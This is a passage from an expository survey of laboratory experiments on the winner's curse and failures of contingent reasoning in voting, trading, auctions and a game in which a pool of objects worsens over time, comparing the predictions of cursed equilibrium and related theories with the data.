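Brocas and colleagues did not include a control version in which nobody had private information. Ali, Mihm and colleagues (2021), in *Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory*, compared two-player games in which one side was informed with games in which neither was. People behaved very differently in the two cases, which suggests that many of them take account of what the other player knows. More people did so when Ali and colleagues removed uncertainty about what the other player would do. This suggests that beliefs about other people are part of the difficulty, although the takeover game results with a human or computer seller did not suggest this.

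Ali and colleagues also studied advantageous selection, where the other side's agreement is good news. People responded less to it than to adverse selection. By varying the feedback on payoffs, the researchers linked this difference to learning. One plausible reason is that people who miss a good deal may never find out what it was worth, as in some versions of the takeover game.

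## Voting with others or after them

In the compromise game, a player's choice matters only when the opponent retreats. Similarly, a committee member's vote changes the result only when the other members are evenly split. If they know something she doesn't, the split is informative, so she should vote as if she had already seen it.

Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, turned this problem into a task for one person and two computers. A jar holds ten balls, some red and some blue, and one is drawn at random. The participant knows how many are red but doesn't see the drawn ball. The computers see it and vote. If it is red, both vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with a known probability and otherwise votes red. The participant votes too, and earns $2 if the majority picks the right colour.

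Both computers vote red whenever the ball is red, so they can disagree only when it is blue. Suppose nine of the ten balls are red, and each computer votes blue half the time when the ball is blue:

| Ball | Computers' votes | Probability | Payoff if she votes red | Payoff if she votes blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Both red | 90% | $2 | $2 |
| Blue | Both red | 2.5% | $0 | $0 |
| Blue | One red, one blue | 5% | $0 | $2 |
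| Blue | Both blue | 2.5% | $2 | $2 |

Her vote makes a difference only in the third row, where the ball is blue. A blue vote earns $1.95 on average and a red vote $1.85, although the ball is nine times as likely to be red as blue. The same argument holds for any number of red balls and any error rate. She only has to notice which combinations are possible, without guessing how the computers behave or calculating any probabilities.

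### What each theory predicts

The participant votes without seeing the computers' votes in the simultaneous version and after seeing them in the sequential version. A rational voter chooses blue in both.

A fully cursed voter knows how often the computers split but thinks a split is equally likely whatever the colour of the ball. With nine red balls, she believes there is a 90% chance that the ball is red when her vote matters, so she votes red. A partly cursed voter does the same if her χ is above 5 divided by the number of red balls, which is 5/9 here. With five or fewer red balls, even a fully cursed voter has no reason to prefer red, so the mistake can be seen only in rounds with at least six.

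Cursed equilibrium predicts the same votes in the simultaneous and sequential versions, for the same reason as in the trading game. CSE also predicts no difference. Under CSE, a voter who sees a split lowers her belief that the ball is red from 9/10 to χ × 9/10, and she still votes red if χ is above 5/9. Only SCE predicts a difference, because its players learn correctly from what they have seen but not from what they imagine. A fully cursed SCE voter chooses red in the simultaneous version and blue once she sees the split.

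### Twenty-two per cent and seventy-six per cent

Esponda and Vespa had 60 students at New York University vote simultaneously with the computers for 45 rounds, each with a different combination of balls and computer rule. Another 58 voted sequentially. Neither group received any feedback until the end. In some rounds the experimenters swapped the colours, so that students could not appear skilled by always voting blue.

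Everyone then voted in two more rounds, in which the computers' votes, if shown, were split, and wrote advice for another participant. Esponda and Vespa counted people as voting correctly if they got both rounds right. Cohen and Li report that 22 per cent of simultaneous voters and 76 per cent of sequential voters did so. An earlier version of the paper, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (Esponda and Vespa, 2012), gives 78 per cent for the sequential group. Someone voting at random would pass this test one time in four, but the people who passed also gave the right reason in their advice.

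CSE can't explain this gap, no matter how χ varies from person to person. One of the two test rounds had seven red balls. Under CSE, anyone with a χ above 5/7 would get that round wrong in both versions, so the two groups should have failed about equally often.

Full SCE correctly predicts that voting sequentially helps, but it also predicts that every simultaneous voter will fail and every sequential voter will succeed. About a quarter of the sequential voters failed even though they could see that the computers disagreed. They then had another 45 rounds, mostly with split votes, and at the end about a fifth of them were still making mistakes. These people may be very cursed in the CSE sense, or they may have paid no attention to the computers.

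Random error is a more serious rival explanation, because mistakes cost much less in the simultaneous version. In the test round with seven red balls, the computers split only about 5 per cent of the time. A wrong vote therefore cost 11 cents on average if the voter couldn't see the computers' votes, but $2 if she could see that they had split.

The extra 45 rounds help to rule this out. In those rounds, the sequential voters recommended a vote to a partner who would play later, usually for the case in which the computers disagreed. The partner would use the recommendation only if the computers did disagree, so a bad recommendation cost as little on average as a bad simultaneous vote. Even so, about 80 per cent of the voters eventually recommended the right colour. Since they were advising on something that had not happened yet, this suggests that naming the event may help almost as much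 as seeing it, at least for people who have already played the sequential version.

Simultaneous voters' mistakes also followed patterns. Including a second group that received feedback, 79 people had not started voting correctly by round 40, and 67 of them voted largely by one of two rules or a mixture of both. Some voted for the colour with more balls in the jar, as a fully cursed voter would. Others voted for the colour that each computer was more likely to choose. When the jar has three red balls and the computers vote blue on a blue ball only one time in ten, the second rule leads to a red vote, although blue is both the more likely colour and the correct vote. People who followed it paid attention to the computers' rule but used it badly. Cursed equilibrium doesn't predict their red vote at any χ.

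Experiments with all-human committees had suggested that voters reason better than this. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey found in 2000 that people vote against their own information when a conviction needs a unanimous jury, as they sometimes should in theory. In 2008, Ali, Goeree, Kartik and Palfrey found few differences overall between simultaneous and sequential voting. Ward found in *Essays in Experimental Economics* that in several versions of a jury game many people voted as if they understood when their vote mattered, but in another version they largely failed to do so.

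Esponda and Vespa argue that when someone who thinks the defendant is innocent votes to convict, her vote doesn't prove that she has drawn the right inference. She may vote that way because she doesn't want to be the one juror who sets him free. People voting with other people also have to guess how the others will vote, and almost any vote is reasonable under some guess.

### What feedback taught

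In the second group of 58 simultaneous voters, participants saw the ball, all three votes and their own payoff after every round. By round 40, 47 per cent had started voting correctly and kept doing so, compared with 19 per cent of those without feedback. In the two test rounds, the shares were 50 and 22 per cent.

People who worked out the answer hardly ever made a mistake afterwards, even when the colours were swapped. This looks more like understanding than like the gradual adjustment of buyers in the takeover game. But half the group had still not learned, and keeping the jar and the computers' rule fixed did not solve this. In the online appendix to the 2014 paper, Esponda and Vespa describe another 59 people who had seven red balls in the jar and the same rule in every round, with feedback and a full history on the screen. By round 40, 49 per cent of them were voting correctly.

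With those numbers, the computers split in about 15 per cent of rounds. Someone who always voted red would lose the prize because of her own vote in about seven of 45 rounds, and her vote would never win it. In the other rounds her vote would make no difference, and she would usually win because most of the balls were red.

Esponda and Vespa then gave hints to everyone who had voted simultaneously in the main experiment. They first asked how likely the ball was to be blue if the computers disagreed, and later whether a participant's vote could change the majority's choice if the ball was red. Of the 76 people who had failed the test rounds, 38 answered the first question correctly and 62 the second, but only one started voting correctly after the first question and five after the second. At least half could work out what a split meant when asked, but most of them did not use this when voting,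 which points to failed contingent reasoning more than to a belief that the computers' votes carry no information.

A written explanation of the right answer helped more. Afterwards, 57 per cent of those who had received no feedback voted correctly in all four of the next rounds, up from 28 per cent. The share rose from 52 to 62 per cent among those who had received feedback. About 75 per cent of all participants voted correctly in the first of these rounds, which was identical to the example in the explanation, but many of them voted incorrectly once the colours were swapped.

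### Practice that did not carry over

Esponda and Vespa also tested whether people who could solve the sequential version would apply what they knew to the simultaneous one. After 93 rounds of sequential play, participants had to advise somebody who would vote without seeing the computers' votes. Only 21 per cent gave the right advice in all three cases, about the same as the share of simultaneous voters who had passed their test without sequential practice. Cohen and Li put the fall from the sequential to the simultaneous version at about 54 percentage points.

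This doesn't fit easily with Rick and Weber's results. They found that playing without feedback and explaining choices in writing both helped people transfer what they learned, and the sequential voters did both.

One explanation is that people had little to learn from the sequential game. Most voted correctly from early on, because it is easy to infer from a split that the ball is blue. The hard part of the simultaneous game is working out when one's vote would matter, and in the sequential game the screen shows this. The ninety rounds therefore gave people a lot of practice at inferring the ball's colour, which they could already do.

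Practising the harder version with feedback was more effective, leading about half of the participants to the right answer. Esponda and Vespa did not have those participants play a different kind of game, so it isn't clear how well their understanding would have carried over.

### The same mistake without private information

Esponda and Vespa ran a third experiment in which the computers knew nothing about the ball. The participant now won $2 if at least one of the three votes matched the ball's colour. The first computer voted at random. The second saw that vote and always voted red if it was blue. At least one computer therefore always voted red, so the participant should have voted blue to cover the other colour.

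By round 40, only 36 per cent of the 61 participants, who received no feedback, had started voting correctly, though this was higher than the 19 per cent in the original game.

Cursed equilibrium predicts no mistakes here, because the computers have no private information and a cursed voter knows how often each pair of votes occurs. SCE allows some mistakes, because its players can also overlook how the second computer responds to the first. If the first computer votes red half the time, and the second votes red half the time after a red vote, a fully cursed SCE voter wrongly thinks that both might vote blue. She therefore votes red when there are eight or nine red balls. She votes correctly when there are seven or fewer, so SCE explains only some of the mistakes.

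### Asking about the case that matters

Seeing the votes gives people new information and also directs their attention to the case where their own vote decides the outcome. In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa separated these two effects by changing only the wording of the problem. The jar had seven red balls and three blue ones. One computer always voted red and the other always voted for the ball's true colour, so a split again meant that the ball was blue.

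Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, report that about 15 per cent of participants voted correctly when they read the problem in its usual form. Under the second wording, the computers' choice would stand if the computers agreed, and participants were asked how to vote if the computers disagreed. Participants still voted before learning anything, but 54 per cent voted correctly.

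A third wording told people that their vote could matter only if the computers disagreed, but didn't ask them to decide for that case. It produced no significant improvement, which agrees with the failure of the earlier hints. People can know that only one case matters and still not imagine themselves in it. Aina, Amelio and Bruett found a related problem: when people revise their beliefs, a signal seems less informative to them if it is hypothetical.

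Esponda and Vespa tested 1,164 people on five problems: the vote, an auction, the Ellsberg problem and two versions of the Allais paradox, in which people's choices between lotteries contradict one another. Between 20 and 70 per cent of people, depending on the problem, chose differently when asked about only the cases in which their choice mattered. The new wording roughly halved the usual mistakes and contradictions in four of the problems. In the other, a version of the Allais paradox, it made about as many people less consistent as more consistent.

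Failed contingent reasoning is not the whole explanation of bad voting, because 46 per cent still voted wrongly under the second wording.

### Learning from a biased sample

In all these experiments, participants knew the odds and the rule the computers followed. Members of real committees often know neither and have to learn from past decisions. This is difficult because they see how a project turned out only if the committee approved it.

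In *Endogenous sample selection*, Esponda and Vespa (2018) gave participants 100 rounds of this problem. In each round, the participant and two computers chose by majority between project A and project B. Project A paid 5 if it was good and 1 if it was bad. Project B paid a known amount that varied between 1.25 and 4.75. Participants weren't told that A was good one time in four, or how often the computers made mistakes. They saw whether A was good only when the majority chose it.

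For 68 participants, the computers recommended A or B at random. For the other 66, they always recommended A when it was good and recommended it one time in three when it was bad. Both groups received the same instructions. In the second group, the computers disagreed with each other only when A was bad, so the participant should always have recommended B. She could have discovered this by looking back at the rounds in which her vote had decided the outcome for A, because A was bad in every one.

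Someone who looks at all the rounds in which A went ahead gets a much more favourable impression of A, because good projects always go ahead and many bad ones don't. Suppose she recommends A whenever B pays less than 3. Half the projects she sees are then good, so A seems to be worth 3 on average and she has no reason to change her cut-off. This is Esponda's behavioural equilibrium, as in the takeover game.

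| Highest payoff from B at which she recommends A | Random computers | Informed computers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, if she is indifferent to risk | 2 | 1 |
| Naive, if she is indifferent to risk | 2 | 3 |
| Average in round 100 | 1.88 | 2.26 |

According to averages in the supplement to the 2018 paper, participants with informed computers recommended A more often than those with random computers, as naive learners would, when they should have recommended it less often. Only a couple of them allowed for the bias in what they saw, and the beliefs that participants reported at the end mostly ignored it. In the earlier voting experiment, where people knew the odds and received feedback, about half had found the right answer. The stakes in the 2018 experiment were low, since a naive participant earned about 94 per cent of the best possible average, but participants with random computers did fairly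 well for similar stakes.

The cut-off of 2.26 is well below the naive prediction of 3. Risk aversion explains only part of the gap. Participants were more likely to change their cut-off, and to change it in the right direction, after a round in which their vote was decisive. Esponda and Vespa estimate that the median participant gave those rounds four to five times as much weight as the others. This had only a modest effect because votes were decisive in just a third of rounds.

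A person who gives extra weight to the rounds her vote decided will end up between the naive answer and the correct one, even if she never realises that the other rounds are misleading. This gives partial cursedness a possible basis in learning, which Eyster and Rabin had doubted existed.

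## Committing to a price or bid, or seeing it first

An investor who wants a share can look at the current price and decide whether to buy, or she can leave a limit order, which tells her broker to buy if the price is at or below a figure she names. With a limit order she commits before she knows the price, much as Esponda and Vespa's simultaneous voters committed before they knew how the computers had voted. If the price reflects what other people know, she should take that into account whichever way she buys.

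### A limit order or a visible price

*Learning from unrealized versus realized prices* (Ngangoué and Weizsäcker, 2019) tests whether people do this. The asset in its market is worth either 40 or 220, with equal probability. Each trader gets a private signal between 0 and 1, which tends to be higher when the asset is worth 220. Someone who knows only her signal s should value the asset at 40 + 180s. Every trader must buy or sell one unit, and the experimenter takes the other side.

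Trader 1 goes first, at a random price between 40 and 220 that carries no information. What he does determines the price for trader 2, who knows the rule:

- If trader 1 buys, trader 2's price is halfway between his price and 220.
- If trader 1 sells, trader 2's price is halfway between his price and 40.

If trader 1 trades sensibly, trader 2's price is what the asset is worth on average, given what he did but not her own signal. She should therefore buy at either possible price if her signal is above ½ and sell at either price if it is below.

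A naive trader 2 ignores the information in the price and buys whenever the price is below 40 + 180s, as do fully cursed and level-1 traders. Suppose trader 1's price is 130 and trader 2's signal is 0.4. Her price will be either 85 or 175. She values the asset at 112, so she buys at 85 and expects to gain 27. But the price is 85 only if trader 1 sold, so his signal was also low. Given his sale and her own signal, the asset is worth only about 73 on average, so she loses about 12 on average by buying.

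In the main experiment, 72 students in Berlin played as trader 2 for 20 rounds. Half placed limit orders, and the other half saw the price before choosing. Since the students playing trader 1 sometimes made mistakes, Ngangoué and Weizsäcker calculated trader 2's best choice from how those students actually played. When this best choice differed from the naive one, trader 2s chose naively 37 per cent of the time with limit orders and 19 per cent with visible prices. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although such situations made up only about one decision in six.

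Cursed equilibrium, CSE and level-k models all predict the same behaviour in both groups. Full SCE predicts the direction of the difference, but it also predicts that every limit order will be naive, and most in these situations were not. But some of the correct choices may have been accidental. Traders overreacted to their own signals, and trader 1s did so too, by a factor of about two in Ngangoué and Weizsäcker's estimates. A trader who counts a signal of 0.4 twice values the asset at about 95 instead of 112. She then declines to buy at prices between those values, which is usually right, even if she has not thought about what the price means.

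Random error may again explain part of the gap, because a limit order covers two possible prices and a mistake about one of them costs nothing if the other occurs. Obvious dominance, which might explain why people did better in the takeover game with two firms of certain value, explains less here. Even when the price is visible, a buyer or a seller can win or lose depending on what the asset is worth, so neither buying nor selling is obviously dominant.

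### What makes an unseen price difficult

Ngangoué and Weizsäcker ran several more versions to find out why traders neglected the price. In one, trader 2's own signal was much weaker, which gave her more reason to pay attention to the price. In another, they removed trader 1 and told trader 2 that a market maker with an extra signal had set the price. This version has the same purpose as the takeover game without a human seller.

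| Version | Naive choices with limit orders | Naive choices with visible prices |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 37% | 19% |
| Trader 2 has a weak signal | 44% | 22% |
| No trader 1 | 45% | 18% |

The gap was at least as large in both new versions. Traders were not neglecting the price merely because they already felt well informed, and they made the mistake even without a human trader 1.

In another version, traders saw one of the two possible prices and said whether they would buy or sell if it turned out to be the real one. They had only one price to think about, but it was still hypothetical. Of their choices, 28 per cent were naive, about midway between the shares in the other two groups. Having to consider two prices at once therefore seems to account for roughly half of the gap, and not knowing whether the price is real for the rest. The evidence for each half is weak, with one-sided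 p-values of about 0.08 and 0.07. Lower stakes could explain the second half, since a choice about a hypothetical price counts only half the time. They don't explain the first half, because the stakes are just as low with a limit order.

Seeing the price did not make people's inferences accurate. Ngangoué and Weizsäcker estimated how much weight traders gave to the information in the price, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 is correct. Pooling the versions, they found a weight of 0.60 with limit orders and 1.85 with visible prices. The limit-order estimate is imprecise, but traders with visible prices clearly overreacted. SCE predicts a weight of 1 for them and CSE predicts a weight below 1, so neither theory accounts for the overreaction.

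Traders saw the asset's value and their own profit after every round, but this had little effect. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, the naive share fell from 40 to 34 per cent with limit orders and from 21 to 16 per cent with visible prices, and neither fall was statistically significant. Traders also had little incentive to improve. They earned an average of about 28 points a round with limit orders and about 31 with visible prices.

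Naive trading may do more harm to later traders. Naive traders tend to buy when the price is low and sell when it is high, which pushes the price back towards the middle and hides what earlier traders knew. Ngangoué and Weizsäcker calculated the price a third trader would have faced from a market maker who assumed everyone was rational. This price would have explained 21 per cent of the variation in the asset's value when traders used limit orders and 27 per cent when they saw the price first.

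### Sealed bids and rising prices

A sealed bid is like a limit order, because the bidder commits to it without knowing what anyone else will do. Concern about the winner's curse began with sealed bids for drilling rights. According to *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, claimed in 1971 that oil companies were earning unexpectedly low returns on offshore leases. Each company bid according to its own estimate of the oil and ignored the fact that, if it won, its estimate was probably too high.

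In an English auction the price rises until only one bidder is left. Bidders who can see their rivals drop out learn from each exit, since a bidder who leaves early must have had a low estimate. Cohen and Li report that Levin, Kagel and Richard compared this format with sealed bids in a 1996 experiment and found that bidders used their rivals' exit prices to overcome most of the winner's curse. Ngangoué and Weizsäcker report that these bidders gave the latest exit too much weight relative to their own signals, which resembles the overreaction to visible prices in Berlin.

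Cohen and Li adapt SCE to auctions of this kind. In their model, a bidder learns correctly from every exit she has seen, but she doesn't think about what the next exit would tell her. When there are many bidders, she has seen nearly all the exits by the end, so she neglects little information. Under fairly general conditions, the winner's average loss shrinks to zero as the number of bidders grows. But in a sealed-bid auction, fully cursed bidders can lose heavily however many rivals they have.

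Watching the price rise does not always help, though. An example is the two-bidder auction that Christopher Avery and John Kagel used in 1997. Each bidder has a signal drawn uniformly between 1 and 4, and the object is worth the sum of the two signals to the winner. The higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. In equilibrium, each bids twice her own signal. A fully cursed bidder bids her own signal plus the other's average signal, 2.5. With a signal of 2, the equilibrium bid is 4 and the cursed bid is 4.5.

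Suppose now that the price rises on a clock and the auction ends as soon as one of them quits. By the time a cursed bidder with a signal of 2 thinks of quitting, she has learned from the other bidder's staying in that his signal is at least 2. Such signals average 3, so she stays in until the price reaches 5. She overlooks that if he quits at that moment, his signal is exactly 2 and the object is worth only 4. Cohen and Li predict the same effect in larger auctions where bidders can't see their rivals leave. They point out that nobody has tested this. An experiment would be a good test of SCE, which predicts higher bids on the clock, because people who simply reason better as they watch events unfold should bid less.

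A Dutch auction starts with a high price that falls until someone claims the object. It is strategically the same as a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays her own bid, because in both a bidder chooses only the price at which she is willing to buy. Equilibrium and cursed equilibrium therefore predict equal bids. But a Dutch bidder sees the price fall without anyone claiming the object, which suggests that her rivals' estimates are low. An SCE bidder takes account of this and bids less. Levin, Peck and Ivanov found lower bids in the Dutch format in a 2016 experiment. They designed it to distinguish mistakes in updating probabilities from failures to see which event matters, and found that both contributed to overbidding.

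### Hearing whether one has won

Bidders in an English auction learn many things at once. Moser isolated one of them in a 2019 experiment by telling bidders only whether their bid was the higher of two, then letting them change it.

The object is again worth the sum of two signals, and the higher bidder pays the lower bid. Each signal is a whole number from 0 to 10 or from 50 to 60, so the average is 30. In equilibrium, players bid twice their signal. A player with a signal of 5 who bids 10 wins only if the other player's signal is lower. She then pays twice that signal, which is less than the object is worth. If she is fully cursed, she adds the average signal of 30 to her own and bids 35. If the other player is also fully cursed and has a signal of 3, he bids 33, and she pays 33 for an object worth 8. She loses 25 whenever she wins against him, because he bids his signal plus 30 and the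 object is worth his signal plus 5.

Both equilibrium and cursed equilibrium predict that players will not change their bids when they hear the result. SCE predicts that they will:

| Signal | Equilibrium bid | Fully cursed first bid | SCE bid after hearing "yours was higher" | SCE bid after hearing "yours was not higher" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 35 | 7 | 43 |
| 55 | 110 | 85 | 75 | 112 or 113 |

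If a player with a signal of 5 learns that her bid was higher, she infers that the other player's signal is between 0 and 4 and lowers her bid to about the right level. If she learns that her bid was not higher, she infers that his signal is at least 5 and may well be over 50, so she raises her bid to 43, which is further from the equilibrium bid than her original bid was. Against a cursed opponent, the new bid wins only when his signal is between 5 and 10, and she loses 25 each time.

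Moser found that players raised their bid about 80 per cent of the time after hearing that it was not higher, and lowered it between 42 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on their signal, after hearing that it was higher. Moser concluded that failures of hypothetical thinking explain a substantial part of the winner's curse, and that models of this failure are more promising than models of wrong beliefs. CSE makes no prediction here, because players never see each other's bids.

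The direction of the revisions is weaker evidence for SCE than it seems, because the adapters in Bonn also moved up after failing to buy and down after buying, without any theory about the seller. Offering people a chance to change their bid may also suggest that something was wrong with it. The size of the revisions is a better test. SCE predicts a much larger change for a player with a signal of 5 who had the higher bid than for one who did not, whereas someone reacting to the result might change by about the same amount in both cases.

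In 2018, Koch and Penczynski changed an auction so that bidders didn't have to work out what winning would imply. According to Ngangoué and Weizsäcker, people overbid less in the changed version, without needing to see anything happen first.

### Bidding against one's own earlier strategy

None of these experiments controls what bidders believe about their rivals. Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010), in *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?*, controlled these beliefs by having people bid first against each other and then against an opponent that used their own earlier strategy. In the second part, a bidder has no reason to be wrong about how her opponent turns signals into bids.

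They used an auction in which the object is worth the higher of the two signals. The higher bidder again wins and pays the other's bid. Bidding less than one's signal never helps, since the object is worth at least that much. Bidding more helps only if the opponent sometimes bids less than his signal. Suppose he never does, and a bidder with a signal of 5 bids 8. The extra 3 matters only if her opponent bids between 5 and 8. She then pays more than her own signal and at least as much as his, so she can't gain and usually loses.

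A fully cursed bidder overbids. If signals are equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, she expects the higher of the two signals to be about 6.4 when her own is 5, and she bids that amount. With a signal of 0 she bids 5. If she overbids because she wrongly thinks her opponent's bids are unrelated to his signal, she should stop when her opponent copies her own earlier bids, since she knows how those depended on her signals.

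Ivanov and colleagues found that people behaved much the same in the ordinary auction as in versions where wrong beliefs were a less plausible explanation for the winner's curse. They therefore attribute all or nearly all of the curse to other errors.

Miguel Costa-Gomes and Makoto Shimoji disputed this in *Econometrica* in 2015. They argued that the conclusion rested on a misuse of theory and that belief-based models are compatible with some of the data. Bidding above one's signal against one's own copy is not always a mistake. If someone bid 20 on everything in the first part, her copy also bids 20, so a bid of 12 in the second part never wins and loses her nothing. An experimenter therefore has to check what each bid would have earned. Economists who later ran the same game also reanalysed the original data, and found that random error combined with wrong beliefs fitted both sets of results.

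The experiment is evidence against false beliefs as an explanation, but not against cursedness as Eyster and Rabin interpret it. A bidder can fail to think through how her opponent uses his information even when the opponent is a copy of herself. *Decomposing the winner's curse*, a 2025 experiment by Nagel, Niederle and Vespa, also used copies of the bidders. Cohen and Li list it among the studies that trace a substantial part of the curse to failures of contingent thinking.

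*The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) compares ordinary common-value auctions with strategically equivalent ones in which bidders are unsure about a probability instead of a value. People overbid substantially in the ordinary auctions, but their bids in the others were consistent with equilibrium. This is a problem for both sides of the debate, because people who neglect what winning implies should overbid in both kinds of auction, whether the cause is a wrong belief or failed contingent reasoning. The experimenters separated the steps in bidding and traced the difference to how people estimated the object's value, not to how they bid given their estimates.

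Fu, Grant and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Language on Decision-Making* that auction winners suffered less from the winner's curse when they used a foreign language, a factor that standard game theory leaves out.

### Practice, and bidding for a living

Avery and Kagel ran their two-signal auction with both inexperienced and experienced bidders. In the best-fitting lines that Cohen and Li report, inexperienced bidders with a signal of x bid about 1.13x + 2.64, and experienced bidders bid about 1.34x + 1.99.

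| Signal | Equilibrium bid | Fully cursed bid | Inexperienced bidders | Experienced bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

The inexperienced bidders' line is statistically indistinguishable from that of fully cursed players. Like cursed players, they bid too much with low signals and too little with high ones. Enjoyment of winning can't explain the underbidding at high signals, because it should raise bids at every signal. It might explain why these bidders bid slightly more than cursed players throughout, including at a signal of 2.5, where cursed and equilibrium bids are the same.

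Experience moved bidders about a quarter of the way from the inexperienced line to the equilibrium one. Their profits make the mistake hard to notice. If both players are fully cursed, the winner pays the other's signal plus 2.5, so her profit is her own signal minus 2.5. She loses money when she wins with a low signal. Since the winner's signal is 3 on average, though, she earns 0.5 per auction. She would average 1 in equilibrium, but she doesn't see that, and because she is making money she has little reason to suspect a mistake.

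In another version, one bidder knew that the object was worth an extra 1 to her. In equilibrium, she always wins because of this small advantage. She bids more, so beating her implies that the object is worth less, and the other bidder bids less. Winning then implies a higher value for the advantaged bidder, so she bids even more, and so on. Fully cursed bidders ignore these implications, so the advantaged one just adds 1 to her bid and wins about 78 per cent of the time. In the experiment, she won between 62 and 71 per cent of the time.

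According to Cohen and Li, the curse also survives when the experimenter releases public information about the object's value. It does fade for bidders with many sessions of practice, whom Kagel and Jean-François Richard called "super-experienced" in 2001. Part of the improvement in such groups may come from a change in who takes part, because people who lose money are less likely to come back.

Long experience outside the laboratory did not have the same effect. In offer auctions, bidders compete to supply something and the lowest price wins, as in a tender for a building contract, so the winner's curse falls on whoever has most underestimated the cost. Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989) found that construction managers, who knew this type of auction from their work, did no better than students.

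Dyer, Kagel and Levin concluded that the curse is probably strongest in new markets and in markets where many participants come and go. Bidders there may leave before they learn to avoid it, and newcomers who have not yet made the mistake replace them.

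## A pool of objects that gets worse over time

A shopper who reaches a farmers' market late in the afternoon chooses from what earlier shoppers left behind. An employer may have a similar worry about someone who has been out of work for a year, since other employers have already had the chance to hire them. In markets like these, adverse selection worsens gradually, and people can judge how bad it is from how much time has passed. Araujo, Wang and Wilson (2021), in *The Times They Are A-Changing*, used a laboratory game to test whether people do this.

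The game has three players and four balls, each worth between 1 and 100 points. Each player starts with one ball of unknown value, and one ball is left over. The players move in the same order in each of three rounds. On a player's turn, the computer flips a coin. If it lands heads, she sees what her ball is worth and makes her only decision of the game, which is whether to keep it or swap it for the leftover ball, whose value she doesn't know. If she swaps, her old ball becomes the leftover one. If the coin lands tails, she waits for the next round. Anyone still waiting in round three sees her ball's value and decides then. Players never see whether anyone else has swapped.

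Just over a quarter of the balls are worth 1, just over a quarter are worth 100, and each number in between comes up half a per cent of the time. The average value is 50.5.

### How quickly the pool gets worse

No one has swapped for the leftover ball before the first mover's turn in round one, so it is worth 50.5 on average. Her cutoff is therefore 51, meaning she should swap any ball worth 50 or less and keep any ball worth 51 or more.

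The second mover has to allow for what she may have done. There was a 1 in 2 chance that she saw her ball's value, and half of all balls are worth 50 or less, so the leftover ball is her discard one time in four. Discards are worth only 13.25 on average, because about half of them are 1s. The leftover ball is therefore worth

¼ × 13.25 + ¾ × 50.5 ≈ 41.2

and he should keep any ball worth 42 or more. By the third mover's turn the figure is down to 34.1. Repeating the calculation gives the equilibrium cutoffs for players who are indifferent to risk:

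| Lowest value worth keeping | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mover | 51 | 35 | 28 |
| Second mover | 42 | 31 | 25 |
| Third mover | 35 | 28 | 23 |

The first mover has the same cutoff in round two as the third mover has in round one, although one more turn has passed. If she is still waiting in round two, she knows she didn't discard anything in round one, so only the other two players can have made the pool worse.

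These cutoffs barely depend on what a player thinks the others' cutoffs are. If the third mover believes that the second mover uses 51 instead of 42, he expects more discards but less bad ones, and his estimate changes only from 34.1 to 34.2. Players need to understand that the others gradually find out what they hold and discard the bad balls, but they don't need to guess in detail how anyone else plays, so wrong guesses about those details can't explain much of any failure. Risk aversion can't explain a constant cutoff either, since players should lower their cutoffs over time whatever their attitude to risk.

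A fully cursed player knows how often other people swap but thinks their swaps are unrelated to what they were holding. She therefore values the leftover ball at 50.5 and uses a cutoff of 51 in every round. A level-1 player who thinks the others swap on a coin flip does the same. SCE appears to give the same cutoff at full cursedness, because its players learn from moves they have seen and nobody sees a swap here. A partly cursed player lowers her cutoff over time, but by too little. With a χ of ½, the second mover's first cutoff would be 46.

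### What the students did

The researchers recruited 336 students at the University of Pittsburgh for 20 sessions, each using one of six versions of the game. Everyone played 21 times. In the main version, with 66 students, the computer put people into groups of three and assigned their positions at random. In the first five games they chose whether to keep or swap. After that they named a cutoff in each round until they saw their ball, and in the last game they named one for all three rounds. At the end of each game they saw what all four balls were worth, but not who had held which.

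In the control version, 33 students played alone. Anyone who swapped received one of the three unheld balls at random. Because nobody else could discard a ball, the right cutoff was 51 throughout.

| First movers' average cutoff | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, games 11 to 20 | 54.8 | 54.1 | 53.9 |
| Control, last game | 52.8 | 52.9 | 53.3 |
| Worsening pool, games 11 to 20 | 46.6 | 43.0 | 39.1 |
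| Worsening pool, last game | 43.5 | 39.9 | 36.3 |
| Best cutoff with a worsening pool | 51 | 35 | 28 |

The control group's cutoffs stayed close to 51, with no trend over time. In the main version, first movers lowered their cutoffs over time, but only by about a third as much as they should have. They also started too low. First movers face the same decision in round one of both versions, yet those with the worsening pool set cutoffs several points lower, making them less willing to swap.

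Few students behaved as if they were partly cursed with a χ of about two-thirds, though these averages might suggest that the typical student did. Araujo and colleagues sorted people by their cutoffs in the last game, counting a cutoff as falling if it dropped by at least 2.5 points between rounds one and two and did not rise afterwards. In the main version, 38 per cent of students had falling cutoffs. Pooled with three of the other versions, the share was 31 per cent of 234 students. Only one of the 33 people in the control group met the definition, so random variation seldom produces a falling cutoff.

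The other 69 per cent are the "two-thirds" who ignored time, although that description is slightly oversimplified. Fifty-three per cent of all the students kept their three cutoffs within 2.5 points of one another, and the remaining 16 per cent varied them in some other way.

### Adjusting an answer without finding out what it depends on

The researchers then looked back at how the same people had played earlier. They had cutoffs from game 6 onwards.

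| | Games 6–10 | Games 11–15 | Games 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling cutoffs: first mover's cutoff in round 1 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 48.7 |
| Falling cutoffs: change from round 1 to round 2 | −6.6 | −7.9 | −8.6 |
| Other students: first mover's cutoff in round 1 | 49.3 | 48.4 | 46.9 |
| Other students: change from round 1 to round 2 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

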